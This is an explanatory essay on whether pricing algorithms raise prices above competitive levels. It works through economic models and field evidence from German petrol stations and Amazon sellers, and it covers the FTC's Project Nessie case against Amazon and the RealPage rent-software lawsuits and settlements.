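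Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 1 − its own price + its rival's price. Each seller's best reply is then to charge (1 + rival's price) / 2. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1.

Now give one seller a bot that instantly makes the best reply to any price. If the slow seller charges *p*, the bot charges (1 + *p*) / 2, and the slow seller's sales are

1 − *p* + (1 + *p*) / 2 = 1.5 − 0.5*p*

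The slow seller earns most at a price of 1.50, and the bot then charges 1.25.

| Speed of the faster seller | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twice as fast | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Instant | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.5625 |

If the bot's price stayed at 1.25, the slow seller could cut its own to 1.125 and earn 1.27. But the bot would respond by cutting its price to 1.06, and the slow seller would earn only 1.05, less than before. So the slow seller earns more by keeping its price high, even though it loses some customers to the bot.

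The bot's reaction resembles a punishment, but a colluding seller normally gives up the profit it could make by undercutting unless its rival cuts first, while the fast seller always charges whatever earns it the most at that moment. It would do the same even if it cared nothing about the future.

Genuine threats reappear when a fast seller can also commit to a pricing formula for a long time. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), the fast seller's program keeps its price high as long as the rival does, and quickly undercuts the rival otherwise. This lets a single seller push up the price of a rival that cares only about its current profit. Brown and MacKay find that buyers can end up worse off than if the two sellers had colluded.

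### Random prices against a no-regret learner

Prices can also stay high when one seller never reacts to anything and the other uses a no-regret learner. The learner's average regret per round, measured against the best single price in hindsight, is guaranteed to shrink to zero whatever the rival does.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) pairs such a learner with a seller that picks a random price every day. The seller with the lower price gets all the customers, costs are zero and the monopoly price is 1. If the random seller is equally likely to pick any price between 0 and 1, a learner charging *p* wins with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. This is highest at *p* = 0.50, so the learner settles on that price and earns 0.25. The random seller wins on the half of days when its price is below 0.50, and earns 0.125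 on average. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero.

The random seller can do better by choosing the probabilities carefully. In numerical tests, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found that with the best probabilities, each seller earns about 0.37 and buyers pay about 0.74. The random seller charges roughly the monopoly price on 37% of days and less on the rest. It chooses the probabilities so that the learner would earn about the same at any price from 0.37 upwards, but slightly more near the top, so the learner settles just below the monopoly price. The learner then sells on the days when the random seller charges its highest price, and the random seller sells on the other days.

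The random seller can't threaten the learner, because its prices don't depend on what the learner does. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the learner also meets the stricter standard of no swap regret, there is a fixed mix of prices for the random seller at which neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to any other program.

An example shows how this standard differs from ordinary no-regret. Suppose two sellers with no costs compete for one customer per round. Over eight rounds, they charge the same price as each other every time: $1 four times, $2 twice, $4 once and $8 once. They split the sales equally, so each earns $10. Neither has any regret by the ordinary measure, because no single price used in every round would have earned more. A price just under $8 would have won one round, just under $4 two rounds, just under $2 four rounds and just under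 $1 all eight, and each would have earned slightly less than $8 in total.

Their swap regret is not zero, because in the round when both charged $8, each earned $4 but could have earned $7.99 by undercutting. Two no-swap-regret learners would therefore have to abandon $8, then $4, and so on down towards cost.

The ordinary guarantee puts no limit on the price. Multiplying every price in the example by 100 would not change the argument, and *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that such patterns exist above any target price. But two learners seem unlikely to reach one by accident. In that paper's tests, standard regret-minimising programs reached the competitive price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove the same for two learners from a common family of programs that nearly always pick the prices that would have earned the most against the rival's past behavior.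 This protection against high prices depends on both sellers using such programs, since a single seller with random prices is enough to remove it.

### Disagreement over the word "collusion"

Calvano and colleagues, following the economist Joseph Harrington, call high prices collusion only when the sellers' strategies sustain them through reward and punishment. The best argument for this definition is that it separates stable high prices from mistakes. A seller that overprices because of poor software will start undercutting once it gets better software, but a seller that expects to be punished for undercutting has no reason to start. A definition based on price alone would also count incompetent sellers as colluding.

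This argument assumes that high prices must come from either threats or mistakes. The market with the fast bot and the one with the random seller are counterexamples. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to cover cases like theirs.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects that only one seller in their example behaves non-competitively. The learner finds the best price for what looks like fixed demand, as any good pricing program should. Collusion requires at least two willing sellers, and a sensible definition must give every seller a reasonable way to avoid it. This is a good reason not to call the example collusion, but buyers still pay about three quarters of the monopoly price. Hartline accepts this and argues that regulators would have to restrain the random seller, whether it is manipulating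 the market or just careless.

Others judge sellers by the prices they charged. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, call a seller's prices "plausibly non-collusive" if its swap regret vanishes for some plausible level of cost. Regulators could base audits on this test, because an outsider can observe prices but not motives. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) describes a seller who flips a coin to choose between a collusive program and an honest one, and ends up using the honest one. The test clears this seller, and the paper argues that no test using only observable data could judge the coin flip. The test also flags sellers whose only fault is using bad software.

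A third proposal, in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025), concerns how people choose the programs. In its model, two designers each choose the learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor of a Q-learner. The simulations covered all one million pairings of 1,000 settings per designer, with 40 runs of 40,000 rounds for each pairing. When each designer chose the best settings for itself, given the other's choice, prices ended only slightly above the competitive level. To reach very high prices, the designers would have had to choose their settings jointly.

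This approach has the advantage of putting responsibility on people, who can explain their decisions. Carissimo and colleagues would treat high prices as illegal collusion if the designers coordinated their settings, and as legal if each designer pursued only its own profit. But their result depends on which choices the designers have. Every program the designers could choose was a Q-learner that explored at a constant rate and set its price at the same time as its rival. If firms can also choose how fast to reprice, as in Brown and MacKay's model, selfish choices are enough to raise prices. A rule that prohibited only coordination between designers would not cover those higher prices.

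Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" altogether because of its legal connotations, and write of supracompetitive prices instead.

### Knowingly choosing software that softens competition

A firm might choose a program because it weakens competition. Hansen and colleagues warn that sellers may have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified", or to deliberately use software that ignores rivals. In Brown and MacKay's example, one of two equally fast sellers would give up as much as 8% of its profit to become half as fast as the other.

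Such a firm passes the first test for an emergent outcome, because its program does the job the firm bought it for. It also passes the third test, because the high price depends on how the programs interact. A UCB program facing a rival whose price is fixed at 0.80 would learn to charge about 0.53.

The second test, whether anyone aimed at the joint result, is harder to apply because every firm wants more profit. One way is to ask whether the firm would still have chosen the software if its rival's prices were going to stay the same. A seller that pays to become slower would not, because being slow would earn it nothing extra if its rival kept charging 1. It pays because it expects its rival to react, so the higher prices are not emergent.

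A seller that pays for faster pricing software is harder to judge. In the example, speed is also worthless against a rival that always charges 1. But a real seller can use speed to keep up with changes in demand or costs. If it would have bought the software for that reason alone, the higher prices are a side effect, even if the seller foresaw them.

The high prices in the random seller's case are emergent if the seller prices at random out of carelessness, but not if it does so to exploit the learner. An outsider could not tell from the prices alone which motive the seller had.

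## Evidence from petrol stations and online shops

In a simulation, the researcher knows which program each seller runs, but real firms rarely reveal when they start using pricing software. Firms that buy it may also differ from those that don't. For example, a well-run petrol station may both try new software and earn more for other reasons. A price increase after adoption may only reflect higher oil prices. Even if the software does raise profits, it may do so by forecasting demand better, without affecting competition.

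### Pricing software at German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to deal with these problems. Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. The authority passes the prices on to websites and apps, so the economists could see what every station charged. According to trade publications, pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017.

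No list of buyers exists, so the economists looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article with the same title. The method uses four measures: how many times a day a station changes its price, how fast it responds to rivals, how strongly it reacts to crude oil prices, and how strongly it reacts to local weather. For each measure, a statistical test identifies the week in which the station's behavior changed most clearly. If the weeks for at least two measures fall within four weeks of each other, the station counts as an adopter. By this rule, about 20% of stations were adopters, and most of them adopted in the summer of 2017.

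The timing suggests that the method mostly detects software. But it could misclassify a station as an adopter if its manager began changing prices more often and responding faster because the station across the road had bought a program. So some markets where both stations seem to have adopted software may have had only one adopter.

To separate the effect of the software from the quality of the station, Assad and colleagues used an *instrumental variable*, which is something that makes adoption more likely but has no other link to the station's profits. They chose the share of the brand's stations that had adopted the software. If most of a brand's stations switch, headquarters has probably offered them training or subsidies, so adoption depends less on the skill of any one manager. The method fails if headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as its general pricing policy.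 In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) therefore also tried the availability and quality of local broadband, which the software needs, and got similar but somewhat larger estimates.

The researchers measured margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price, so that they would not mistake changes in fuel costs for an effect of the software. The 2021 draft gives the clearest breakdown.

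| Stations in the market | Stations that adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | No significant change |
| Two | One | No change |
| Two | Both | +3.2 cents a litre (38%) |

The last row implies that the margin was about 8.4 cents before adoption. Average pump prices in those markets rose by 4 cents a litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

According to Clark and Ershov, the final version found that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% in markets with two or three stations that had all adopted. Earlier studies of coordination between petrol stations had found similar increases. The estimates changed as the method changed, and in 2020 Assad and the same co-authors had put the increase at 28% in markets with two stations that had both adopted. But every version found that margins in these small markets rose only where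 all the stations had adopted.

### A year's delay

According to the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. This delay fits a program that learns by trial and error, which takes time. If the software had matched rivals' prices by a fixed rule, or reacted faster than a person could, margins should have risen almost at once.

Once both stations had adopted pricing programs, each also became more likely to answer its rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. These changes came at about the same time as the higher margins, and Assad and colleagues infer that the programs had learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

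If so, they learned quickly. A station that changed its price 20 times a day would make 7,300 changes in a year, whereas the Q-learners in the Calvano experiment took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. Commercial programs train on past prices, sales and costs before they go live, so they have less to learn afterwards. Their developers disclose little about how they work, so outsiders can't check whether this training is enough to explain the difference.

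People may have done some of the learning instead of the software. Managers could have relaxed the limits on the software as they came to trust it, or a developer could have changed the program in an update. Clark and Ershov report developers' statements that most customers let the software run without intervention, which counts against the idea that managers relaxed the limits but doesn't rule out an update. The data in the 2021 draft also end in December 2018, about 18 months after most stations adopted the software, so in many markets the higher margins were visible for only about half a year. A local change in competition during those months could be mistaken for the end of a learning period.

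### Amazon sellers that reset their prices

Researchers know more about the pricing rules on Amazon because sellers choose them from a menu. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff found that sellers who started using a repricing tool cut their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by nearly 10%. This is what one would expect from bots that undercut the cheapest rival.

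Some sellers instead choose a *resetting* rule, which returns to a high price once undercutting has pushed the price down to a chosen minimum, in the hope that rivals will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, Musolff found that competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted such a rule. If the same market went through both changes, a price of $100 would fall to $90.33 and then rise to $100.63.

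An example shows why resetting can be profitable. Two sellers offer the same shoe, have no costs and take turns to set a whole-dollar price. At a price of *p* dollars, the cheaper seller sells 20 − *p* pairs and the other sells none, so the monopoly price is $10. Seller A always undercuts by $1. Seller B does the same, except that it raises its price to $16 whenever undercutting would mean charging $4. After each increase, A charges $15, B charges $14, and so on, until A reaches $5 and B returns to $16.

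Over this 12-turn cycle, the lower of the two prices averages $9.58, and the sellers together earn 89% of the monopoly profit. B earns less than A, about $38 a turn compared with $50, because it loses sales every time it raises its price. But if B used A's rule, the two would undercut each other down to the floor and earn almost nothing. Musolff's own model likewise implies that the average price over a cycle is the monopoly price.

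Sellers who reset may also raise their prices because costs have gone up, so Musolff needed to isolate the effect of the reset itself. The repricing company that supplied the data sometimes missed scheduled resets because it had too many price changes in its queue. On days when the reset went through, competitors' prices were about 1.2% higher than on days when it failed, and the Buy Box price was 1.9% higher. Since the overload came mostly from activity on unrelated products, this is good evidence that resets make rivals raise their prices.

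Musolff describes the practice as tacit collusion, but B has no way to punish A and doesn't need one, because A's rule already raises A's price when B raises its own. The resetting seller is trying to bring about the higher price, so it isn't an emergent outcome. Sellers with daily cycles usually reset at around four in the morning, when a high price loses few sales. RepricerExpress advertised night-time resets as a way to push up all competitors' prices.

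The overall effect on shoppers has probably been small so far. Price cycles were still relatively rare in Musolff's data, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

Brown and MacKay developed their model from the price records of five large online retailers of allergy drugs. Some retailers could change their prices every hour, others only once a day or once a week. The faster retailers generally charged less for the same products. The model also predicts that the faster seller charges less, although its speed can raise both sellers' prices. In the earlier example, the bot charges 1.25 and the slow seller 1.50.

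However, a retailer with lower costs would also charge less, and firms that are good at software may also be good at buying cheaply. The records also can't show what all five would charge if they repriced at the same speed, which is the important comparison. Lee (2026) cites the work in *Who Leads and Who Collects* as evidence that uneven adoption of faster technology raises prices for all sellers, but that conclusion comes from the model, and the data only make it plausible.

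In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and Weinstein (2022) nevertheless consider the problem serious enough to need a policy response. They argue that such algorithms are already widely used, including by Amazon and Walmart.com.

### Project Nessie

In its 2023 complaint against Amazon, the Federal Trade Commission described a secret algorithm internally code-named Project Nessie. Amazon allegedly used it to raise prices where it expected other online stores to follow. The FTC, as quoted by GeekWire, puts the excess profit at more than $1 billion. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the FTC alleges that Amazon first ran tests in 2010 to check whether other retailers were tracking its prices.

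Like resetting, the alleged method relies on rivals' price-matching rules. If every rival copies Amazon's price, Amazon can raise it and lose few customers to them, so its most profitable price is close to the monopoly price.

Amazon says the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie. In a statement quoted in Search Engine Land's *Amazon’s ‘secret ad pricing scheme’ revealed in previously redacted documents*, the company said that its price matching sometimes made prices unsustainably low and that Nessie was meant to prevent this. It said the project ran for a few years on a subset of products, did not work as intended and ended several years ago.

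On this account, Nessie curbed downward price spirals. The two descriptions are compatible, because a program that raises a price and waits for rivals to follow can correct a price that is below cost or inflate one that was already profitable. Amazon's records of costs and prices when Nessie acted could show which was more common.

No court has yet decided the question. In 2024 Judge John Chun allowed the FTC's case to proceed but dismissed some of the states' claims, as Fortune (2024) reported. The court moved the trial from October 2026 to 9 February 2027, according to MLex's *Amazon loses bid to keep October 2026 trial date*, and then to 29 March. Both sides filed their final pretrial answers on 25 November 2026, and Chun will decide the case without a jury, according to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a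 dispute over whether delays to a related California trial should postpone the FTC trial again.

The FTC and the states also say that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Much of that dispute concerns a practice other than Nessie, in which Amazon denies the Buy Box to sellers whose products are cheaper on other sites, and the $11 billion is not an estimate of Nessie's effect.

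### Studies that find lower prices or no effect

Zhao and Berman's *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* gives a reason learning programs might lower prices. In its simulations, sellers' programs set both a price and a bid for advertising space. When searching takes shoppers a lot of effort, the programs learn to bid less against one another. Advertising then costs the sellers less, and prices can settle below the competitive level.

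In the study's Amazon data, which cover more than two million products, algorithmic pricing is similarly associated with lower prices where shoppers look at few products and higher prices where they compare many. Berman told Knowledge at Wharton that advertising matters more for products like toothpaste, while electronics buyers search and compare much more. According to Zhao's presentation of the study, however, its measure of algorithm use is based on how closely sellers' prices move together. Prices can also move together because sellers share a supplier, so the result is weaker evidence about software than a record of which sellers used it.

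A field study of supermarkets found no sign that electronic shelf labels led to surge pricing, according to Rady School of Management's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels* (2025). Prices still changed uniformly across each chain, and most short-term changes came from promotions that manufacturers had planned in advance. The study didn't test for collusion, but it does show that shops able to change prices instantly may choose not to.

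An article from the American Antitrust Institute (2025), which campaigns for stronger competition enforcement, argues that when real pricing algorithms lower prices, the reduction is short-lived and higher prices follow. Musolff's results show how this can happen, but not that it usually does, since most of the products had no price cycles.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

The German study is especially useful because different explanations predict different results in its three kinds of market.

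| Explanation | Only station adopts | One of two adopts | Both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better forecasts of demand | Margin rises | Adopter's margin rises | Margins rise |
| One seller reacts faster | No change | Margins rise | No change |
| Programs learn to punish price cuts | No change | Little change | Margins rise after a delay |
| Programs' estimates go wrong together | No change | Little change | Margins rise, perhaps after a delay |
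| **Result in Germany** | No significant change | No change | Margins rise after about a year |

Better forecasting fits the evidence poorly, because it should also help a station without competitors. This test is imperfect, since the study counted a station as a monopoly if it was the only one in its postcode, and some may have had a rival just over the boundary. Unequal speed also fits poorly, because it should raise margins where one station adopts an algorithm and leave them unchanged where both do, the reverse of what happened. It may well matter among online retailers, though.

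Separating learned punishment from shared errors is much harder. The immediate replies to price cuts suggest punishment, because programs that only misjudge demand have no need to react to a rival. But an ordinary competitor might also match a price cut to keep its customers. The Calvano experiment could settle this by forcing a price cut and checking the programs' strategies. A petrol chain could do something similar by cutting prices at randomly chosen stations and recording how long its rivals' cuts lasted, though it still would not see the rivals' programs.

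Den Boer and colleagues consider it unproven that autonomous collusion threatens competition. The German results are the best field evidence that it might. If the programs did learn to avoid price wars by themselves, the higher margins were an emergent outcome. Assad and colleagues know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any petrol brand or software firm. They also don't know whether neighbouring stations bought their software from the same company. If the stations did, one program may have been setting prices for both, with access to both stations' data.

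## Shared pricing software and the RealPage rent cases

Neighbouring petrol stations in Germany may have shared a software supplier, and many large American landlords certainly did. The landlords' supplier was RealPage, a Texas company and the largest seller of software that recommends rents for flats. Since 2022 renters, the federal government and several states have accused it of helping landlords to raise rents together.

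Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, estimate that landlords use RealPage's software for about 4.2 million flats. That is 10% of rented homes in American metropolitan areas, but over 30% of those in buildings with at least 20 flats. Local shares can be far higher, as in Irvine, California, where 72 of the 78 apartment buildings in their data used pricing software in 2019.

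### From lease data to a recommended rent

RealPage has sold three pricing products. AI Revenue Management and its predecessor, YieldStar, take data directly from the programs landlords use to manage leases and collect rent. Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought from a competitor in 2017, relies on figures that landlords enter themselves.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a court filing that explains the government's settlement with RealPage, lists the data that the first two products collect, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and projected occupancy. Most of this data is confidential. Anyone can look up the rent a competitor advertises, but not the rent its tenants agreed to pay or how many of its flats it expects to be empty next month.

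RealPage uses data at two stages. In training, it builds models from many landlords' past records. One model predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat at a particular property, and two others predict how likely current tenants are to renew. At the second stage, which the department calls runtime, a landlord runs the software to price its own flats. According to the department, the software drew on competitors' confidential data at this stage too.

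The exact formula is secret, but the main steps are roughly these:

1. The software forecasts how many flats of each type will become vacant and how many people will apply for them.
2. It compares the forecast with the number of leases the landlord wants to sign by a certain date.
3. It looks at where the building's rents stand among its competitors' and estimates how strongly demand will respond to a change in rent.
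4. It recommends a rent, subject to built-in limits.

Suppose a landlord needs to let 20 two-bedroom flats in the next two months, and the forecast is 14 new leases at the current rent. The software would normally recommend a lower rent. If the forecast were 26, it would recommend a higher one.

The department objected to some of the software's built-in limits, known as guardrails. The software calculated a floor and a ceiling from competitors' data, and its recommendations could go above the ceiling but not below the floor. For example, if the range is $1,400 to $1,800 and the forecasts alone would lead to rents of $1,350 in one building and $1,850 in another, the average would be $1,600. The floor raises the first rent to $1,400 while the second stays at $1,850, so the average rises to $1,625. The software can then use the higher rent to calculate the floors for competing buildings.

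Managers could accept or review each recommendation, and landlords could turn on auto-accept to apply recommendations automatically. The department alleged in its amended complaint (reprinted in Federal Register, 2025) that RealPage pushed clients to use auto-accept and made declining a recommendation slower than accepting one.

### One landlord's demand or the whole group's

RealPage explains in a document for customers that its software uses anonymised rent data from many sources to estimate how sensitive demand is to price. Much of the economic dispute is about whose demand the software estimates.

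Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a typical landlord loses about 3.3% of its tenants if it raises rents by 1% and its neighbours do not. If every large building in their data raises rents by 1%, together they lose only 1.3%, because tenants have fewer cheaper places to go. Software that used the first figure would recommend the rent that maximises each landlord's own profit. Software that used a lower figure, reflecting the demand its users face as a group, would recommend higher rents that maximise their combined profit. Calder-Wang and Kim could not tell from RealPage's public documents which figure its software used.

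### The complaint and the defence

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage on 23 August 2024, and on 7 January 2025 they added six property management companies as defendants. They alleged that the landlords and RealPage had agreed to share confidential data and to use software that aligned their rents. They also alleged that RealPage had monopolised the market for such software because rivals without the same data could not compete.

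According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a RealPage executive told a landlord that competitors' data could help it find "a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase for the day". One landlord said that using other subscribers' data to suggest rents was "classic price fixing". These remarks are good evidence of why customers valued the software, but they do not establish how it calculated rents.

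The amended complaint added allegations of direct contact between competing landlords. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) summarised allegations that landlords regularly phoned competitors for information and met in RealPage user groups. The trade publication Multifamily Dive described an allegation that Greystar, the country's largest property manager, shared its standard auto-accept settings with its competitor Willow Bridge on request. A landlord could use those settings to judge how closely a competitor would follow the software's recommendations, but not to forecast demand.

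RealPage denied wrongdoing. It said that landlords could follow, modify or ignore its recommendations, and that a building's own supply and demand mattered much more than a competitor's rents. According to Lawyer Monthly, it also said that it often advised clients to lower rents when the market required it. In court, it argued that the government had not shown that RealPage had enough market power to influence rents (Fowler, 2025, *RealPage Says Missing Market Power Dooms Antitrust Suit*).

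Landlords could refuse the software's recommendations but reportedly accepted 80–90% of them, a figure Calder-Wang and Kim take from press reporting. This figure alone supports neither side, because landlords would accept most recommendations from a program that forecast demand well or from one that raised everyone's rents profitably. Refusals would weaken any coordination but not necessarily end it, since rents could still rise if most landlords followed the software most of the time.

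The argument about market power is stronger nationally than locally. People looking for a flat in Irvine cannot easily avoid high rents there by moving to Cleveland, where only 4% of the buildings in the data used pricing software.

### Rents in slumps and booms

Calder-Wang and Kim could test some of RealPage's claims because they knew which landlords used which program. They pieced together adoption dates from archived industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles, then matched the dates with yearly rents and occupancy at 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They compared adopters with non-adopters of similar quality in the same metropolitan area.

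| Year | Adopters' rents compared with non-adopters' | Adopters' occupancy compared with non-adopters' |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7% lower | 0.4 percentage points higher |
| 2012 | 0.7% higher | 0.5 points lower |
| 2015 | 2.7% higher | 0.7 points lower |
| 2018 | 2.0% higher | 0.5 points lower |

The 2009 figures support RealPage's claim that its software also lowers rents. In a recession, a landlord who sets rents by habit may keep asking last year's price and end up with empty flats. Software detects falling demand sooner. The difference in 2009 was about $52 on a monthly rent of $1,400.

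The evidence that lower rents filled more flats is weaker. All three of Calder-Wang and Kim's statistical methods found lower rents in 2009, but only one found a statistically significant rise in occupancy that year. One method used a company's exposure to the software in other cities as an instrumental variable, a technique also used in the German petrol study. This method estimated that adopters' rents were 16% lower, which seems too large a difference for the software alone to explain, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

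Higher rents and lower occupancy in the boom years are harder to interpret, because an alert landlord acting alone would raise rents early when demand grows and accept a few more vacancies, and so would a group of landlords maximising their combined profit.

To separate these explanations, Calder-Wang and Kim looked at how adopters' rents and occupancy varied with the number of nearby buildings using the same software. If the software only helps landlords react quickly, the two should rise or fall together as more neighbours adopt it. In a boom, for example, slow landlords charge too little and take tenants from adopters, so with fewer of them nearby, adopters can charge more and still fill more flats. If users are pricing as a group, their rents should rise and their occupancy should fall.

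Calder-Wang and Kim found the second pattern. Their estimates imply that if the share of flats in a neighbourhood using YieldStar rose from 10% to 60%, YieldStar users' rents would rise by about 2% and their occupancy would fall by 2 percentage points. The pattern for LRO was similar. At this local level, the share of flats using one program had no significant effect on the rents of the other program's users. But rising costs in neighbourhoods where the software was spreading could produce the same pattern, so they also tested for coordination more directly.

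### A test for coordinated rents

Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between flats of different sizes, ages and prices. They used these estimates to calculate two markups over cost for each flat. The first assumes that the landlord considers only its own profit. The second, which is larger, assumes that the landlord also considers the profits of all other landlords using the same software.

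Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of the landlord's cost. The cost of running a building should not depend on how many similar flats compete with it nearby, so a correct theory of how landlords set rents should produce cost estimates that are unrelated to local competition.

For 2009 to 2017, the theory of joint profits fit the data better both among YieldStar users and among LRO users, with test statistics of at least 2.2, above the usual threshold of 1.96. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. After RealPage bought LRO, the test was inconclusive about whether all users of the combined company's software were fully coordinating. This is consistent with other evidence that RealPage kept running the two programs separately.

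The contrast between the two groups is the most persuasive part of the result. A general housing shortage would affect landlords whichever program they used, so it would not readily explain coordination among landlords who used the same program but not between those who used different ones. But the test only shows which of two theories fits better, and it depends on a correct model of how renters choose.

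Calder-Wang and Kim stress that the rents they found are consistent with coordination, but that they did not observe anyone coordinating. RealPage could have built landlords' joint profit into its pricing formula. The software could also have underestimated how many tenants leave when a single landlord raises its rent, if its users' rents had usually risen at the same time. Hansen and colleagues' simulated sellers made the same mistake.

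Better information alone could also raise rents. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper, presents a method for finding which rents landlords with better information might charge without colluding. Only rents outside that range would require an explanation such as the threat of punishment.

### How much coordination may have cost renters

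Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added about $25 a month, or 1.4%, to the average adopter's rent in 2019. Across 4.2 million flats, that is $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year, though their paper gives the annual total as $1.5 billion. If all RealPage users had priced as a single group, the average increase would have been $53 a month.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) gave a larger figure, $70 a month, or $3.8 billion for 2023. The council calculated this cost by assuming, without testing, that users of the software set rents to maximise their combined profit.

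The council's method was also simpler. Its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) takes two figures from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. A single building that raises its rent by 1% loses 4.79% of its tenants, but if all buildings do so together, they lose only 1.93%. The appendix then interpolates linearly between these figures according to the share of flats using the software. If a quarter of flats use it, a 1% increase across that group would lose it 4.79 − 0.25 × 2.86, or about 4.08%, of its tenants.

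Economists can turn these figures into rents with a standard formula:

*most profitable rent = cost / (1 − 1 / percentage of tenants lost)*

For a flat that costs $1,200 a month to provide, the formula gives a rent of $1,517 for a landlord acting alone and $1,590 for one in the group, a difference of about $74. With the later figures of 3.26% and 1.30%, the difference rises to $147. Calder-Wang and Kim's full model finds only $25 to $53, so the straight-line shortcut is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

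The council acknowledged that it held renters' sensitivity fixed, regardless of the level of rent or how other landlords reacted. It also left out any benefit from better forecasting, so its $70 figure does not measure the software's total effect on rents. RealPage complained that the council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024).

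Two things suggest a modest effect. In Calder-Wang and Kim's model, 79% of tenants who leave a building in the data move to rented housing outside the data, so even a large group of landlords would lose many tenants by overcharging. Full buildings also limit the gain from coordination. A PYMNTS article that draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol explains that a nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive competitor. It therefore already puts little pressure on that competitor's rent, and coordinating with it adds little.

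Even $25 a month would matter to many tenants, though, and the estimate leaves out landlords who do not use the software but raise their rents when their competitors raise theirs.

### Settlements without a trial

RealPage and the Justice Department settled on 24 November 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that RealPage admitted nothing and that no court had ruled on the facts. Under the deal, RealPage agreed to change its software but, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press, paid no damages.

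| Part of the software or service | New rule |
|---|---|
| Live pricing | Only the property owner's own data or public data, with two exceptions |
| Training data | At least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Floor and ceiling | The same percentage of leeway in both directions, chosen by the landlord |
| Auto-accept | Each landlord sets its own limits |
| Target number of leases | No artificial reductions |
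| Meetings of landlords | No discussion of pricing strategies or of trends based on confidential data |

Under one exception, if a building has too little history of its own, RealPage may use data from another owner's building, but only one in a different metropolitan area. The other exception allows limited use of competitor surveys from before 30 September 2024. RealPage also may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations.

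These rules should stop one landlord's current vacancies from influencing a competitor's rent. Competitors can still use the same models, which RealPage may train on many landlords' older records. If those models underestimated how many tenants leave when rents rise, using older data would not correct the error. But the settlement makes such an error less likely by barring RealPage from training its models on rents, except for one that predicts renewals.

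The government will appoint a monitor for three years and can extend the term by up to 18 months. It can also inspect RealPage's code. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026. The North Carolina attorney general's office told WSOC-TV that the settlement was only between RealPage and the federal government and that the state's case was still active, although the headline of MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) suggested that the deal also covered the states.

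Several landlords settled separately. The *Final Judgment* (2026), entered on 2 March by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, bars Greystar from using software that draws on other owners' confidential data, unless the software complies with RealPage's settlement. Greystar also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, but the court had not yet approved that deal in March, according to Courthouse News Service.

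LivCor, another landlord, reached a federal settlement in December 2025. It also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and the judge entered the judgment in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). The government filed its proposed settlement with Willow Bridge on 6 July 2026. Neither LivCor nor Willow Bridge admitted wrongdoing in its federal settlement.

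Renters' own lawsuits, which a federal court in Tennessee handled together, produced the largest payment. The total is $359,925,000, according to the official website run by Angeion Group, which handles claims. The settlements cover people who rented at a property licensed to use RealPage's software between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025. The court approved them in October 2026, according to a filing described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The defendants who settled denied wrongdoing.

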